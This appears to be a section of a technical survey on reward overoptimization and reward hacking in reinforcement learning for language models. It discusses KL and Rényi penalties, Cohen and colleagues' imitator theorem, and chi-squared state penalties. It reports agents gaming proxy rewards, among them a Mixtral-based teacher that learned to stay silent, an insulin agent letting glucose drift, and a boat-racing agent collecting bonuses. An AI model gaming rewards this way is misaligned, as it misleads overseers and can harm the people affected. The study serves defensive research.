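If reward models are light-tailed, the positive theorem seems to rule out the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think it happens anyway because errors depend on the true reward. They give an example in which the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But almost all of the highest scores come from mediocre replies with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push the average true reward much past 1. Light tails therefore don't guarantee protection from overoptimization unless the error is also independent of the true reward, which it probably isn't in real reward models.

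Sampling also reveals little about extreme scores, because a sample of 30,000 would almost certainly miss a score with a one in 100 million chance of occurring. Saab's simulator tests of the Gripen had the same weakness. Ordinary use rarely reaches the dangerous region in either case, but pushing the system hard reaches it much more often. This rarity gives some protection during training, since an agent that learns from its own samples may never encounter the enormous score. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

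They also point out that a bounded reward avoids the problem. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.07. The bound has to be reasonably tight, because a cap of 20,000 in the example would still allow a gain of about 15 for 0.01 nats. It also has to apply to each reply. If developers cap the average instead, an agent near the cap gains most by reducing its KL divergence, which favours rarer and larger errors. A cap can also make the reward wrong. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss beyond the cap.

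### A steeper penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, it is

1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^α,

where P is the new policy and Q the reference. As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios between the two policies. In the example with the 1/t² tail, the divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats in every row of the table, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The change resembles an engineer's switch from an absolute-value penalty to a squared one, which does more to restrain large moves.

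Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for tails such as e^(−√t), which are heavy but fall faster than any power of t. Their theorem does not cover power laws. For a 1/t² tail, Hölder's inequality shows that a fixed divergence of any order above 2 still limits the gain, but order 2 does not, because the scores have infinite variance. A developer would therefore need to know something about the tail before choosing the order.

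In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and deliberately made its reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10. An eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561 without changing which reply ranks higher. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off. They found the same pattern when a model attacked a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens, where the extreme scores came from the reward model's weaknesses.

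The comparison is flawed because Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergence of a given policy is never smaller than its KL divergence. The Rényi penalties were therefore heavier as well as steeper, and a larger weight on the KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

### An imitator that cannot rule things out

A better penalty still needs a good reference policy. The reference for a language model is usually a model trained to imitate human writing. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked whether keeping an agent's behavior close to the imitator's also keeps it close to that of the people being imitated.

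Keeping an agent close to an imitator of people may not keep it close to the people themselves, because KL divergence depends on the order of the policies. Suppose people never wipe a server without permission, but the imitator does so one time in 1,000. Training the imitator reduces the divergence of the people from the imitator, which is only 0.001 nats here, so the imitation looks almost perfect. An agent that always wipes the server without permission diverges from the imitator by 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

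More training data would presumably reduce the imitator's mistakes in familiar situations. The main theorem is about unfamiliar ones. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how people act, prefers shorter programs, and updates its beliefs perfectly. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that describes how people act, and add a clause that says: once event E has happened, do whatever earns close to the maximum reward.
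2. If E has never happened, the original and the amended program make identical predictions about all the data so far. No amount of such data can favour one over the other.
3. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial probability. If the clause takes 30 bits, the amended program is about a billion times less likely than the original, and it stays that way until E happens.
4. When E does happen, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a billion. An agent that switches to it has a total KL divergence of at most 30 · ln 2, or about 21 nats.

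That total covers all of the agent's remaining actions. After a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator assigns a high probability to the amended program, and therefore to more actions of the same kind, so further ones add almost nothing to the total.

A clause that describes how to plan for maximum reward would probably take far more than 30 bits. At 1,000 bits the limit is 693 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is 0.0007 nats per action, which a developer who looked only at the average per action would hardly notice.

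The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because, as simple events occur in it, the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

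The key assumption is that the imitator stays uncertain about what humans would do in situations it has never seen. The result is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is also harmful and the agent is capable enough to find out how to get it. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so no real model is one. A real model might extrapolate human caution to new situations more confidently than the ideal one would, or less confidently.

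### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of the problem in Mixtral, an open language model. In a written conversation, the agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. A separate model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each student reply sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the design of the agent's network guaranteed that its total KL divergence from that policy stayed within 10 or 20 nats over the conversation.

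The agents learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral, so it scored 0.5 while using very little text. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the 256 tokens. A language model comparing transcripts chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

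Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of every 22,000 real conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the agent was much further from people than from the imitator. In longer conversations with the same total divergence of 20 nats, the teacher was silent in a larger share of turns, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

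The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited the imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern, in this case silence, but no unprecedented event was needed first. The flaw in the reward was also easy to find.

The closest parallel in control engineering is Doyle's counterexample, where a guarantee that holds for the true state disappears once the controller relies on an estimate. With a KL penalty, the estimate is a model of the people the agent should resemble. The cause of the failure is closer to that of bursting, in which dangerous parameters aren't ruled out because they fit quiet data as well as safe parameters do. A burst produces data that can correct the estimate, but an agent's first harmful action might be too serious to accept as a way of correcting it.

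### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two models remain, equally plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the files | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
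| Compress them | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Delete them | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 80%, so the cautious imitator asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. If the average is the reference, an agent can delete the files every time with a KL divergence of 3 nats. If the cautious imitator is the reference, the divergence is infinite even if the agent deletes them only occasionally.

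As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the demonstrator, which is never larger. The designer can make the chance of losing the true description as small as they like by keeping more models, but this leads to more requests for help.

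Those requests become less frequent over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. A probability that falls as 1/√t meets this condition, but there would still be about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and they would never stop completely.

Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language model. A group of separately trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same possibility. They also expect the method to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

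### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Even with a perfect reference policy and no extreme scores, an agent can take actions close to the reference policy's and still reach a very different state. Suppose a plant keeps 99.9% of any deviation from one step to the next, and the reference policy's actions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that shifts every action by 0.1 has a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats per step. But the shifts build up until the average state has moved by 100, which is 4.5 times the state's standard deviation of about 22 under the reference policy. The KL divergence between the two distributions of states is then 10 nats.

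Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this problem in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health, but the proxy put more weight on the price of insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin at each step and stay close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

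Rohrs's adaptive controller failed similarly when a small disturbance slowly pushed up its gain. In both cases, small effects accumulate, and a check on each step would miss them. Adding up the KL divergence over the whole run, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, would reveal the drift in the plant example. But if an agent runs indefinitely, the total from any constant shift also grows without limit.

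Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on average differences in actions can guarantee that a higher penalised score means a higher true reward. In their counterexample, the agent eventually moves from a good state to a bad one, which the proxy wrongly prefers. If the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, and the agent with 2 in 1,000, the KL divergence is about 0.0004 nats for each step in that state. With time weighted towards the near future, the bad state accounts for two thirds of the agent's time in the two states, compared with half of the reference policy's.

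### What a penalty on visited states guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. They use the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of P/Q − 1 under the new policy P. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²).

Their guarantee starts from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward while the reference policy is running. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under that policy,

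true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift the average of that remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ². For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the shift is at most 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, but a proxy gain of 0.2 does not guarantee any improvement.

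The main assumption is the correlation, which has to hold only on average under the reference policy, so the proxy can be badly wrong in states that the reference rarely visits. Both rewards also need a finite variance, which a 1/t² tail doesn't have. A 1/t³ tail does, and there the chi-squared guarantee holds even though a KL penalty can fail completely, including one on visited states. Using the guarantee also requires an estimate of r, and therefore at least some measurements of the true reward.

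The guarantee may also be too cautious to be useful. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the formula never guarantees a gain. In such a case, an agent that maximised the guaranteed amount would have no reason to leave the reference policy.

In practice the agent can't compute how often it visits each state, so a second network estimates this by learning to tell the two policies' experience apart. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with higher numbers better:

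| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevent the disastrous results of using none. On the glucose task, the policy trained with the KL penalty on actions does no better than the reference policy, while the one trained with the penalty on visited states and actions achieves most of the possible improvement. These results use the best weight for each penalty, chosen by the true reward, which a developer usually can't see. The penalties on visited states also tended to work over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice.

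When a language model writes a single reply, the KL divergence between actions, added up over the reply, equals the KL divergence between states. This is because the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once agents use tools or hold long conversations, because the same action can then lead to different results.

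### When the improvement is further away than the hack

Penalising visited states relies on the assumption that cheating takes an agent further from the reference policy than honest improvement does. Suppose the proxy scores are 10 for the reference policy, 14 for an honest expert and 30 for a cheat, and that the expert diverges from the reference by 2 and the cheat by 4. After the penalty, the expert outscores the reference only if the penalty weight is below 2, and outscores the cheat only if it is above 8, so no weight ranks the expert first.

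Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens in four small grid worlds. In each world, they trained a safe reference policy, a cheating policy and an expert, then looked for a weight that would rank the expert first. They never found such a weight in one world, where an agent can flip a switch that makes rocks appear more valuable than diamonds. In the other three, they found one in anywhere from none to all of the ten runs, depending on how they added randomness to the policies.

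The test is strict because it considers only three policies. A penalised agent could settle on a fourth policy that improves on the reference without matching the expert, as happened on the glucose task.

Their own method needs no fixed reference policy. When an agent receives an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of it, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of the reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In the grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial experience without cheating, and it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also can't correct a flaw that the agent has already learned to value. For example, an agent in a boat-racing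 game collected bonuses instead of finishing the race. An agent that had already learned to value those bonuses would keep accepting experience that led to more of them.
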